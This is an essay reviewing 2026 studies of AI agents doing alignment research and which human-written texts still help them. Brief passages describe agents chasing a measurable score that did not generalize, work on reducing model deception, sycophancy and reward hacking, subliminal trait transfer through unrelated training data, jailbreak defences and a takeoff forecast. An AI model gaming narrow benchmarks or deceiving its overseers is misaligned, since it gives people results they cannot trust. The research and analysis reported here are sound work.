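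Six agents worked on each question in Station, a simulated research community where agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A supervising agent made them stick to their research plans for a minimum period. The system also made them periodically consider whether a human researcher would find their work important.

Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand. They counted a part as recovered only if the agents' final report included a similar finding and evidence for it. An AI model graded the reports, and its grades largely matched those from a blinded expert check. For comparison, Du and Chung ran two other research systems with the same amount of time for experiments.

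| Subject of the withheld paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing network | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in language model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

Station recovered 62.7% on average. The other systems ran on some of the same models and did much worse, so memory of the papers can't be the main explanation. How the agents were organised mattered a great deal. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the pauses for reflection, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

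The agents tended to miss findings that built on earlier ones. In the planning task, they found where the network represented its future moves, but not that it planned in both directions. In the memory task, the original paper set out to explain how networks forget, but the agents often tried to improve the networks' performance, which gave them a clear score. A text with that kind of explanation will probably stay useful longer than a list of first observations.

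As with the bibliographies, somebody had already done part of the work by choosing questions that had led to good papers. One author of the planning paper, which Chung co-wrote, rated 24 agent proposals that went beyond the paper's findings and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

Du and Chung also gave the agents a current alignment question about *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated training data, such as strings of numbers. The agents found that the trait stopped transferring well when the trainable add-on that carries it was too large, and that a few directions within the add-on accounted for most of the effect. Human researchers reported both findings in a paper that appeared after the agents' knowledge cutoffs. The agents also found a way to restore the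 transfer, which Du and Chung believe is new.

This was a single run, and Du and Chung searched its output by hand for promising findings, so it doesn't show how often agents achieve this. The finding about size may also need qualifying. According to the title of a July 2026 forum post by Lawrence Feng, which they cite, subliminal learning happens at every size, given the right learning rate and enough data. Still, someone who had spent months writing up these results for future models would have saved them less work than she expected.

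Recovering a finding by experiment still takes far more work than reading it. One Station run takes roughly 1,800 agent responses (300 rounds with about six agents each), plus the experiments themselves, to recover part of a paper that an agent could read in one step. Du and Chung's results suggest that agents can already reconstruct many experimental findings, but the reconstruction date for those findings hasn't arrived.

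### Recording what leaves no trace

An agent can retest an abandoned approach and may find a flaw, but it can't learn whether the original team stopped because of that flaw or because it ran out of money or lost interest. Only the flaw is a reason for others to avoid the approach. An agent can also make a vague problem precise in several ways, but it won't know which one the researcher had in mind unless she is available to ask and remembers.

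Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that ordinary papers seldom help here. The 2023 proposal to save process data was meant to fill this gap. It suggests that alignment researchers keep their edit histories, meeting recordings, code histories and messages. Those willing to go further could record their screens and keystrokes, or talk through what they are doing. A model could then learn to predict a researcher's next change to a half-finished document and her responses to reviewers' comments, whereas finished papers show only the end result.

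Narrating work takes more time than saving an edit history. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had recorded himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating his normal work would make it take 10 to 20 per cent longer. If that holds for the senior researcher, her 500 hours would cover the extra time needed to narrate 2,500 to 5,000 hours of work, or more than a year of full-time research. The proposal nevertheless recommends that most people narrate only occasionally, if at all.

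Recordings can also expose private conversations and unpublished research that might be dangerous if misused. Some people might avoid the field if researchers came to expect constant recording. The proposal therefore calls for voluntary participation and suggests letting researchers store their own data.

I have more doubts about the training method. The proposal is mainly about models that imitate people. According to the proposal itself, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) would need much less of this data. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so recording every keystroke looks less worthwhile than it did in 2023. The usefulness of a plain list of abandoned approaches doesn't depend on imitation, because an agent can read the list while it works.

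Knowledge can also be impossible to recover but worthless. For example, nobody will reconstruct the typing errors in a researcher's first draft, and no agent will need them.

### How long each kind of text stays useful

Gwern wonders whether people have anything left to write for models beyond plain observations that nobody has recorded and the most esoteric findings of researchers at the frontier. He advises against writing syntheses of existing documents. He judges an unusual style by whether a model could produce it on request. For a joke that depends on obscure allusions, he suggests asking a model to explain it and keeping the joke only if the model fails.

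The researcher could apply the same test to her note. She would give a current model the public papers, ask it to write the note, and keep only the parts of her own version that the model left out or got wrong. She would have to word the request carefully, since someone who knows the answer can easily reveal it in the request. The test also measures today's models, but the ones that matter may come later. Gwern expected that better models might make much of his advice obsolete.

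Nobody has measured how long alignment texts stay useful. I inferred the ranking below from these studies. It starts with the texts that models will probably stop needing first.

| Kind of text | How a model could do without it | What would end its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and explanations of published work | Read the same papers and write its own | Models write reliable reviews |
| Ideas and methods that follow from published work | Propose many and choose among them | Models can tell which ideas are worth testing |
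| Results of cheap experiments | Repeat them | Agents run such checks routinely |
| Results of expensive experiments, or of work on private models | Repeat them, given money and access | Computing time and access become plentiful |
| Problem statements and criteria for success | Guess what researchers want, or ask them | Models state the problems at least as well as people do |
| Unrecorded observations and reasons for abandoning an approach | Nothing would replace them | The subject stops mattering |

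The order will not hold for every text. An explanation that connects two distant fields could stay useful longer than the result of a cheap experiment. A record of why a method failed becomes useless once nobody uses the method, even though no model could have reconstructed it.

The ranking suggests cutting the introduction to the method from the three-page note, since a model can write it, and keeping the report of the failure, which saves an experiment. The researcher should give more space to the three repairs she tried and why she stopped. She could dictate that part in half an hour. Gwern advises making a text either quick and low-effort or slow and excellent, and this part doesn't need polish because unrecorded facts are useful even in rough notes.

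## What automated alignment researchers gained from papers and human ideas

Models can recover many published ideas without reading the original text, but an expert's text might still improve their research. Chen and colleagues tested this directly in an August 2026 study of agents working on ten measurable alignment failures. (This is not the Chen who tested whether models could recover ideas from a reading list.) The team gave some agents an expert's idea, let others choose their own, and compared the results. They also ran some agents without the literature.

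### How the agents worked

Each researcher agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce one type of failure in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. These failures included sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and deception, which is knowingly making a false statement under pressure.

The librarian agents first compiled their shared survey of methods. Each entry gave a method's main idea, when it would or wouldn't help, its training objective, and the settings needed to reproduce it.

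Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, searched the web again, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring agent approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Separate software scored the result, and the agent posted the score and code to a forum that the other four could read. Agents could also add to the survey. One agent working on sycophancy added a recipe from two recent papers for keeping a model from losing old skills, with advice on using it in a model as small as theirs.

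Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model improved from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on them, so a method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scored 40%. If a method brought no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score was zero.

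The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check could miss drops of up to about 11 points. The winning methods made all ten models somewhat worse at following instructions.

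Earlier that year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had used an agent to reduce sycophancy and political bias. The August study added a comparison with human researchers.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the idea itself had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

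The human ideas covered seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

This comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix a method that scored zero because it failed to improve one benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of that many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their 28 participants.

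The size of the agents' advantage also depends heavily on how the results are summarised. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, and the 20% is an average over all six human proposals. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human proposal, the agent method is only 20% better.

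The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working 6.4 hours cost about $128, and one person working eight hours costs $1,200. The $4 excludes GPU costs, and neither figure includes the time people spent choosing the benchmarks and checking them by hand.

### Starting from a researcher's idea

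But the senior researcher would be writing for the agents, not competing with them, so it matters more whether they do better with her idea than without it.

Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from a different one of the 30 human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve on it, but after giving it a fair trial, they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In 30 other runs, on the same failures and models, agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

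A further test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) examined whether several ideas would help more than one. Seven teams of five agents received no human idea, seven shared one idea, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. The five different ideas made the early search more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, nearly all the methods in every group belonged to one family.

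The deception results suggest a reason. The best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. The researcher had based her idea on published work, including a test of a similar technique on the same model the agents were trying to improve. The agents could find the same papers, so her idea gave them little they wouldn't have found anyway.

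Chen and colleagues say that the experiment tests whether one more suggestion helps, not whether human ideas help, because both groups read the same literature, which already contains human ideas. All the suggestions were methods of the kind that follow from published work. Nobody gave the agents a list of unpublished failures or an account of why a promising approach had stopped working. The result counts against spending 500 hours on proposing methods for well-measured problems, but it provides little evidence about the senior researcher's note.

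### Taking the literature away

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with some parts of the system removed to see which parts mattered. They compared the best score among the first 150 methods in each run.

| Internet access | Literature survey | Shared forum | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes, prepared beforehand | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
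| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7% when they didn't. If the difference is real, the survey had a large effect, raising the score by about two-fifths.

Chance could account for much of the survey's apparent benefit, and perhaps all of it. Each row in the table is a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. In the first two rows, the complete system, which had both the survey and the internet, scored six points below the run with only the survey. Web searches might have distracted the agents, but chance is a simpler explanation.

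Even the agents without a survey could draw on the literature, because Claude Opus 4.8 had learned about much of it in pretraining, and the standard technique for sycophancy dates from 2023. So the experiment compares agents that had papers in front of them with agents that could only remember them. Providing a recent or obscure result might make more difference than this experiment suggests, because the agent would have no memory of it.

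Existing papers seemed to help, though the evidence is weak, and an extra human suggestion added no measurable benefit. People wrote the papers, but AI systems found them and turned them into recipes. No run compared the librarians' survey with an expert's, which would have been the best test of whether an expert should write a guide to the field.

Some evidence from outside AI research suggests that her guide would be better. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI tools with a human review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. None of the five tools found more than half of the articles without access to university subscriptions, while two coding agents found far more once they had it. But the tools' syntheses lacked the insight of an experienced researcher. Most alignment papers and posts are free to read, so access should be less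 of an obstacle there. If the tools are also weak at synthesizing alignment research, an expert would do better to correct the librarians' survey than to compile her own.

### How closely the agents followed the field

The agents relied heavily on the approaches that dominate the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following the 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from imitating good answers to preference optimisation once it scored better.

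On sycophancy, most of the gain seems to have come from one known technique. When Chen and colleagues allowed only plain imitation of example answers, with complete freedom over the data, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When they also allowed self-distillation, which here keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%, and with no restrictions it was 26.4%. These were again single runs, but the differences are much larger than those in the survey test. They suggest that a text describing the right technique could greatly help an agent that didn't know it, though these agents already did.

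In two further runs, agents could train a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, and the share of the gap it closed rose from 23% to 34%. On power seeking, the rating rose from 42 to 66, but the share of the gap closed stayed at 41%. The requirement led agents to methods rated more surprising than the experienced researchers' proposals, which scored 36 and 41.

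The novel methods did not consistently make the models safer. Chen and colleagues audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one model invents adversarial conversations to test another. The novel power-seeking method did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel sycophancy method did worse and barely improved on the untrained model, even though it had gained 11 points on the benchmarks. This result is another reason to doubt the survey's nine-point gain, which comes from the same sycophancy benchmarks.

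An expert who disagrees with the standard approach might therefore contribute more than one who refines it. If agents build on whatever the literature favours, a well-supported warning about a dominant method could affect most of their work, provided the librarians find it and record it under "when this would not help".

### When a vague direction helped

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers seems at first to contradict the August result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect labels. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

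Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Unlike the $4 in the August study, this includes the cost of training models. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system.

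Each of the nine agents started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some data more weight. Agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human score. The directions seem to have helped a lot, though Wen and colleagues compared only one team that had them with one that didn't.

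The agents did much worse when they were given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after early bad results. They also did worse when they had to follow a prescribed workflow. These findings come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

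The two studies may be consistent. The August agents received specific ideas, whose variety soon disappeared, while the earlier agents received broad directions that kept their searches varied for longer. Nobody gave the August agents broad directions, and they also ran on a newer model and had a literature survey, so it is unclear whether such directions would still help. If they would, an expert could write a list of them in an afternoon.

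In a case study in *Pando* (2026), a paper on interpretability methods, human advice had mixed effects on a research agent's work. The agent worked for 25.5 hours and received 22 messages from people, none of which pointed it towards any of its nine breakthroughs. After almost four hours, however, a suggestion to try radical approaches got it to stop making small adjustments, and it then came up with a successful approach of its own. Later encouragement to look for ground-breaking ideas led to four and a half hours of experiments that all made performance worse.

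Wen and colleagues also compared ways for agents to share findings. Copying every finding into each agent's own workspace, where it could browse and come across results it wouldn't have known to search for, worked better than having agents search a remote database. So if the people running the agents put the senior researcher's note in the workspace, the agents might find it without searching.

The agents' own logs could become an even larger record of failed attempts. Wen and colleagues suggest making them searchable and using them to train later agents. When Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs by AI agents on a set of research engineering tasks, failed runs made up 90.2% of the total cost. Not every failure was an avoidable repeat, but a good record could prevent some of them. As agents do more of the experiments and log them automatically, an expert's records will matter mostly for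 earlier work done by people.

### What other agents gained from instructions and hints

Several tests outside alignment give a better idea of which texts help. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents worked on tasks with and without "skills", packages of instructions for a type of work. Human-curated skills improved performance for all 18 combinations of model and software. On three of these combinations, agents also wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks. The curated skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the agents' own skills lowered it by 8 to 12 points.

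AI systems have since caught up with human writing on the same benchmark. *Skill∞* (2026) describes an automatic method for improving skills. Agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with its skills, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% with none. The automatic method led in three of the eight fields tested (software engineering, media and mathematics). So the earlier evidence for human writing seems to apply more to instructions that a model writes in one go than to what models can write once they have a way to improve their drafts.

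More instructions don't always help agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested the files that programmers add to a software project to explain it to coding agents. The agents followed the files and tested their work more thoroughly, but they did not solve significantly more tasks. This may be because an agent can learn much of what such a file contains by reading the code, whereas a good skill supplies a procedure the agent lacks.

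Older tests point the same way. In *ACADREASON* (2025), which used research problems from academic papers, hints about method usually helped models most and background information helped least. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents trying to reproduce known ways of speeding up model training gained more from pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps, than from any other single hint. But *InnovatorBench* (2025) found that giving agents a correct solution helped them design training objectives and rewards but made them worse at preparing data, because they tried to copy the solution exactly and couldn't implement it. Newer models may no longer have this problem.

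*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) also shows how much thinking a hint can replace. In the experiment, agents measured a material's thermal properties with a simulator that sometimes left out important physics. For each property, an agent gave a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. The score rewarded narrow ranges and heavily penalised those that missed the true value.

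At its default setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ranges that contained the true value only 62% of the time when physics was missing. Asking agents for wider ranges didn't help. Telling them the right strategy improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, though their ranges contained the true value hardly more often. With the maximum amount of reasoning, Opus improved more than tenfold without the advice, but the Claude models that improved this way needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning. Advice could therefore partly replace a large amount of extra reasoning. It would have been less useful to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose ranges contained the true value 94% and 99% of the time at their default settings.

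### Research without a score

Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks because progress on them is easy to measure. An agent could try about 150 methods and learn from each result. Anthropic suggests that this many attempts may make up for a lack of research taste, since an agent that can test everything cheaply doesn't need to predict what will work.

That doesn't carry over to questions like what would count as evidence that a model is hiding its aims. No software can score the answers, so a person has to judge each one, and nobody can judge 150 carefully in two days. Good advice about which approaches to take seriously should save more work here. It is also harder to tell whether the advice was good, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents' mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. The finding that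 human ideas added nothing is therefore weak evidence about conceptual work.

Even on measurable problems, the agents depended on people to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues ran three teams of agents on jailbreaks, each with only one benchmark to improve. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three teams' respective benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the average change was close to zero. The agents had solved the problem they were given, but it was defined too narrowly. In the 60 runs that compared human and agent directions, every agent had several benchmarks that people had chosen and checked, so the comparison didn't measure the value of choosing and checking them.

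Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, so agents working this way have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Someone would still have to notice the failure and record the examples, which an expert who has seen the failure could do in far less than 500 hours.

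## How soon models become research partners, by kind of work

An AI system that can find the bug in a failed training run may not be able to tell whether the run was worth starting. So the senior researcher can't plan around a single date when AI systems will be able to do research. Agents can already use her notes on how to run an experiment, but it may be years before any AI system can make good use of her reasons for backing one research programme over another.

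Figures from OpenAI show how much depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowered the success rate by only 11 points. The rates for different kinds of task were much further apart. (Two of those below come from iXBT's summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).)

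| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Some kinds of task may be longer than others, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated as the agents improved. The low rate for building environments matters for alignment because researchers still lack good tests for many failures.

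### Four kinds of alignment work

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa tried to work out what his team should stop doing by hand. He argues that AI systems will automate a task sooner if people can check the result with little effort, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, training data for that sort of work is plentiful, and the task draws on few fields. These properties tend to occur together, so he sorted alignment research into four categories.

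| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Run a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Work out what a feature inside a network represents | Agents could take over much of the experimental work by mid-2027 |
| Turning vague concerns into precise questions | Define "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI help, with no leap within 18 months |
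| Strategic judgment | Decide which research directions to pursue | Probably the last to go, and not within 18 months |

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith ranks kinds of work in a similar order, based on how people evaluate the results. Work that improves a number is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary science is harder, but experiments and proofs can settle disputes. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can only think about the result and argue. But he expects automated experiments to help with conceptual work, for example by testing ways to judge research that people can't easily check. If that works, progress on the easier kinds of work could make models research partners on the harder kinds sooner.

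### Carrying out a specified experiment

In September 2026, six months after Africa's forecast, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

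Africa's upper limit of 12 months ends in March 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of the longer tasks unaided, so work inside a frontier company isn't yet "almost fully automated". Alignment experiments on small open models, such as those in the August study by Chen and colleagues, are closer to that point.

Africa based part of his forecast on the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He started from 14.5 hours, which a colleague considered too high, and assumed a doubling every 129 days. He got horizons of about two days by October 2026 and four to five days by April 2027, but he seems to have counted 24-hour days. In 40-hour working weeks, the same growth gives about one week by October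 and nearly three by April.

METR can't currently confirm figures that high. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Those tasks also come from software and research engineering, so results on them are weak evidence about conceptual work. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests their horizon is much shorter on real research than on METR's tests. Real tasks are probably less self-contained, and the person who set them may not have written down everything the agent needs to know.

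Context and code notes help with this kind of work, and agents can use them now. According to Africa, Anthropic blamed insufficient context and tools for much of what its models still couldn't do, and responded with shared documents and better tools. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The senior researcher could write down which settings make training unstable, which dataset contains mislabelled examples, and which scripts people run in the wrong order. But these notes go out of date when the software changes, and an agent can write a new one after fixing a problem, so they deserve only a small part of her 500 hours.

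### Open-ended work within a field

In open-ended work, a researcher knows the field's methods but must decide how to apply them. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), two case studies based on research questions from unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be too critical when someone else answers their question. Still, the outcome fits the pattern in OpenAI's figures, in which agents can do much of the work without reliably producing a result an expert would accept.

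Africa expected well-specified mathematics to lag behind experimental machine learning by roughly 6 to 12 months. That now looks too cautious. In March, he reported a best score of 37.5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But a grader can check the answers to these problems. Africa also passes on an argument that theory will be slower to automate because it is hard to verify whether someone has chosen the right abstraction, and FrontierMath doesn't test that choice.

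AI systems have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. The Argentine news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

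Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Claude did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but the rise is too large to dismiss for that reason. The measure doesn't show whether Claude can choose the tasks.

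Agents can already use problem statements for this kind of work if someone checks the results. The most useful statements probably warn about what goes wrong. Africa's example is Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. A strong team with AI tools still made slow progress because many difficulties were hard to anticipate. In one case, the members of an AI jury agreed too often for their votes to count as independent. Any team could lose weeks before noticing this, but a problem statement could explain it in two sentences.

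A well-stated problem must also be worth handing over. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* asks whether the work splits into short, parallel pieces with a trustworthy measure of success, and how directly a solution would help to align very capable systems. An agenda may solve a harder problem than necessary. In the essay's made-up example, one group tries to stop models from scheming by making them robust against every kind of attack, while another uses interpretability tools to find and protect the parts that encode the model's objectives. With equal help from AI, the second group would probably finish first.

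The essay's remaining criterion is whether AI companies would be convinced that the problem matters, since they will probably control most of the AI labour. The essay argues that they are unlikely to devote their whole automated research budget to infra-Bayesianism, a highly mathematical approach to alignment, even if it were the best path. A researcher with an unfashionable problem may therefore need to explain to the agents how to solve it and also persuade the people who run them that it matters.

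### Turning a vague concern into a precise question

Africa thinks most alignment agendas are stuck at this stage. For three of the five he considered, the researchers explicitly said they hadn't found the right precise questions. For example, researchers speak of a model's "persona", which could mean a state the model tends to return to, a hidden variable that explains its behaviour, or a cluster in its internal activations. Each definition leads to different experiments, so a team can spend a year carefully measuring the wrong one.

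A model can propose twenty definitions in a minute, but someone still has to recognise which one captures the original worry. Africa expected AI help to about double the speed of this work and did not expect a leap before roughly September 2027. He called his quantitative evidence "thin" and asked readers for benchmarks that test the skill.

Academic scientists seem to divide the work similarly. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked the model what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. These findings show how scientists choose to use the model, not what it could do if they asked for more. All three authors work for OpenAI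 or hold a contract with it.

If the senior researcher turns a vague concern into a precise question, agents doing open-ended work can use the resulting problem statement at once. Its usefulness depends on what work it leaves to the reader, and she has already done the step she found hardest. Her time is therefore worth more here than the forecast of slow automation might suggest.

A text meant to teach agents to find such questions themselves would instead record the definitions she rejected and the counterexample that ruled out each one, such as a model that met her definition of honesty by giving answers too vague to be false. According to Africa's forecast, agents working alone won't get much use out of these records before late 2027. An AI research assistant could use them sooner, because the researcher talking to it can reject its bad proposals.

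### Judging what is worth doing

Strategic judgment includes setting a research agenda, deciding which threats deserve attention, and weighing conflicting evidence about whether a model is trustworthy. Africa reports that one person he consulted thought people might have no better views than AIs by the end of 2026, a prediction he called highly speculative. In the autumn, however, OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents still lacked research taste. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents struggled with judgment and with planning experiments, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of human correction. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

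Some of the same researchers doubt that their advantage will last. One who works on pretraining said he was better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure he would stay better for long. Africa allows for the possibility too. Taste may be a product of reasoning and search, in which case it could improve quickly as they do.

Company safety thresholds are a poor guide to when models will become research partners. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. The tests, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, include finding out why an experiment failed, making a small program run faster and training a small language model in less time. Each has a right answer or a score, and none requires the model to decide which experiment to run next.

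For this category, a researcher can best record her judgment by writing down which projects she would back, how confident she is, why, and what would change her mind. There is no good evidence about when agents will be able to use such a record well. She still has reason to start it before she writes problem statements, which can wait until agents are ready for them. If she waits to record her judgment, hindsight will distort it, because once a project has failed, she will remember having doubted it whether or not she did. Ten minutes of dictation before each funding decision or project review would preserve what she actually thought, and a later reader could compare it with the results to see when her judgment was worth following.

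Such records may also turn out to be unnecessary. Africa cites an argument he attributes to Carlsmith: several independent lines of evidence could make the case for a system's safety reasonably easy to verify. People might then mostly need to gather and weigh technical results, and would rely little on strategic judgment that only a few experts have. Africa treats the question as unresolved.

### Why safety research may speed up later

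These dates depend on how quickly AI speeds up alignment research, but AI also speeds up capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, predicts that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

The forecaster rated five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research on seven factors, such as the length of tasks, the quality of feedback and how far computing power limits progress. The ratings run from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning that AI will speed up the area more easily, and combine the forecaster's judgment with answers from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. After weighting, capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04, while tests for dangerous capabilities scored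 highest among the safety areas at 5.93. Research on better pretraining algorithms scored only 5.37 because its experiments need so much computing power.

Feedback contributed most to the gap between the two groups. Capabilities research averaged 7.5 on that factor and safety research about 3.4, since it is easier to tell whether a model has become faster than whether it has become more honest. Computing power was the main factor in safety's favour. It supplied over 70% of alignment theory's total score, so even that low total seems too high. Safety research would do better if progress depended more on computing power than the forecaster assumed, but the factor's weight would have to more than double for the two groups' overall averages to be equal.

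The forecaster spent about a week on this forecast and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. A commenter objected, reasonably, that once AI systems can do week-long tasks, testing whether a new one is better will take a long time. The commenter expects this to slow capabilities research unless developers find a quicker test that they trust. Many areas of alignment research could still proceed through tasks that take minutes or hours.

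So far, however, the measured acceleration is in capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions still made up a small part of the work.

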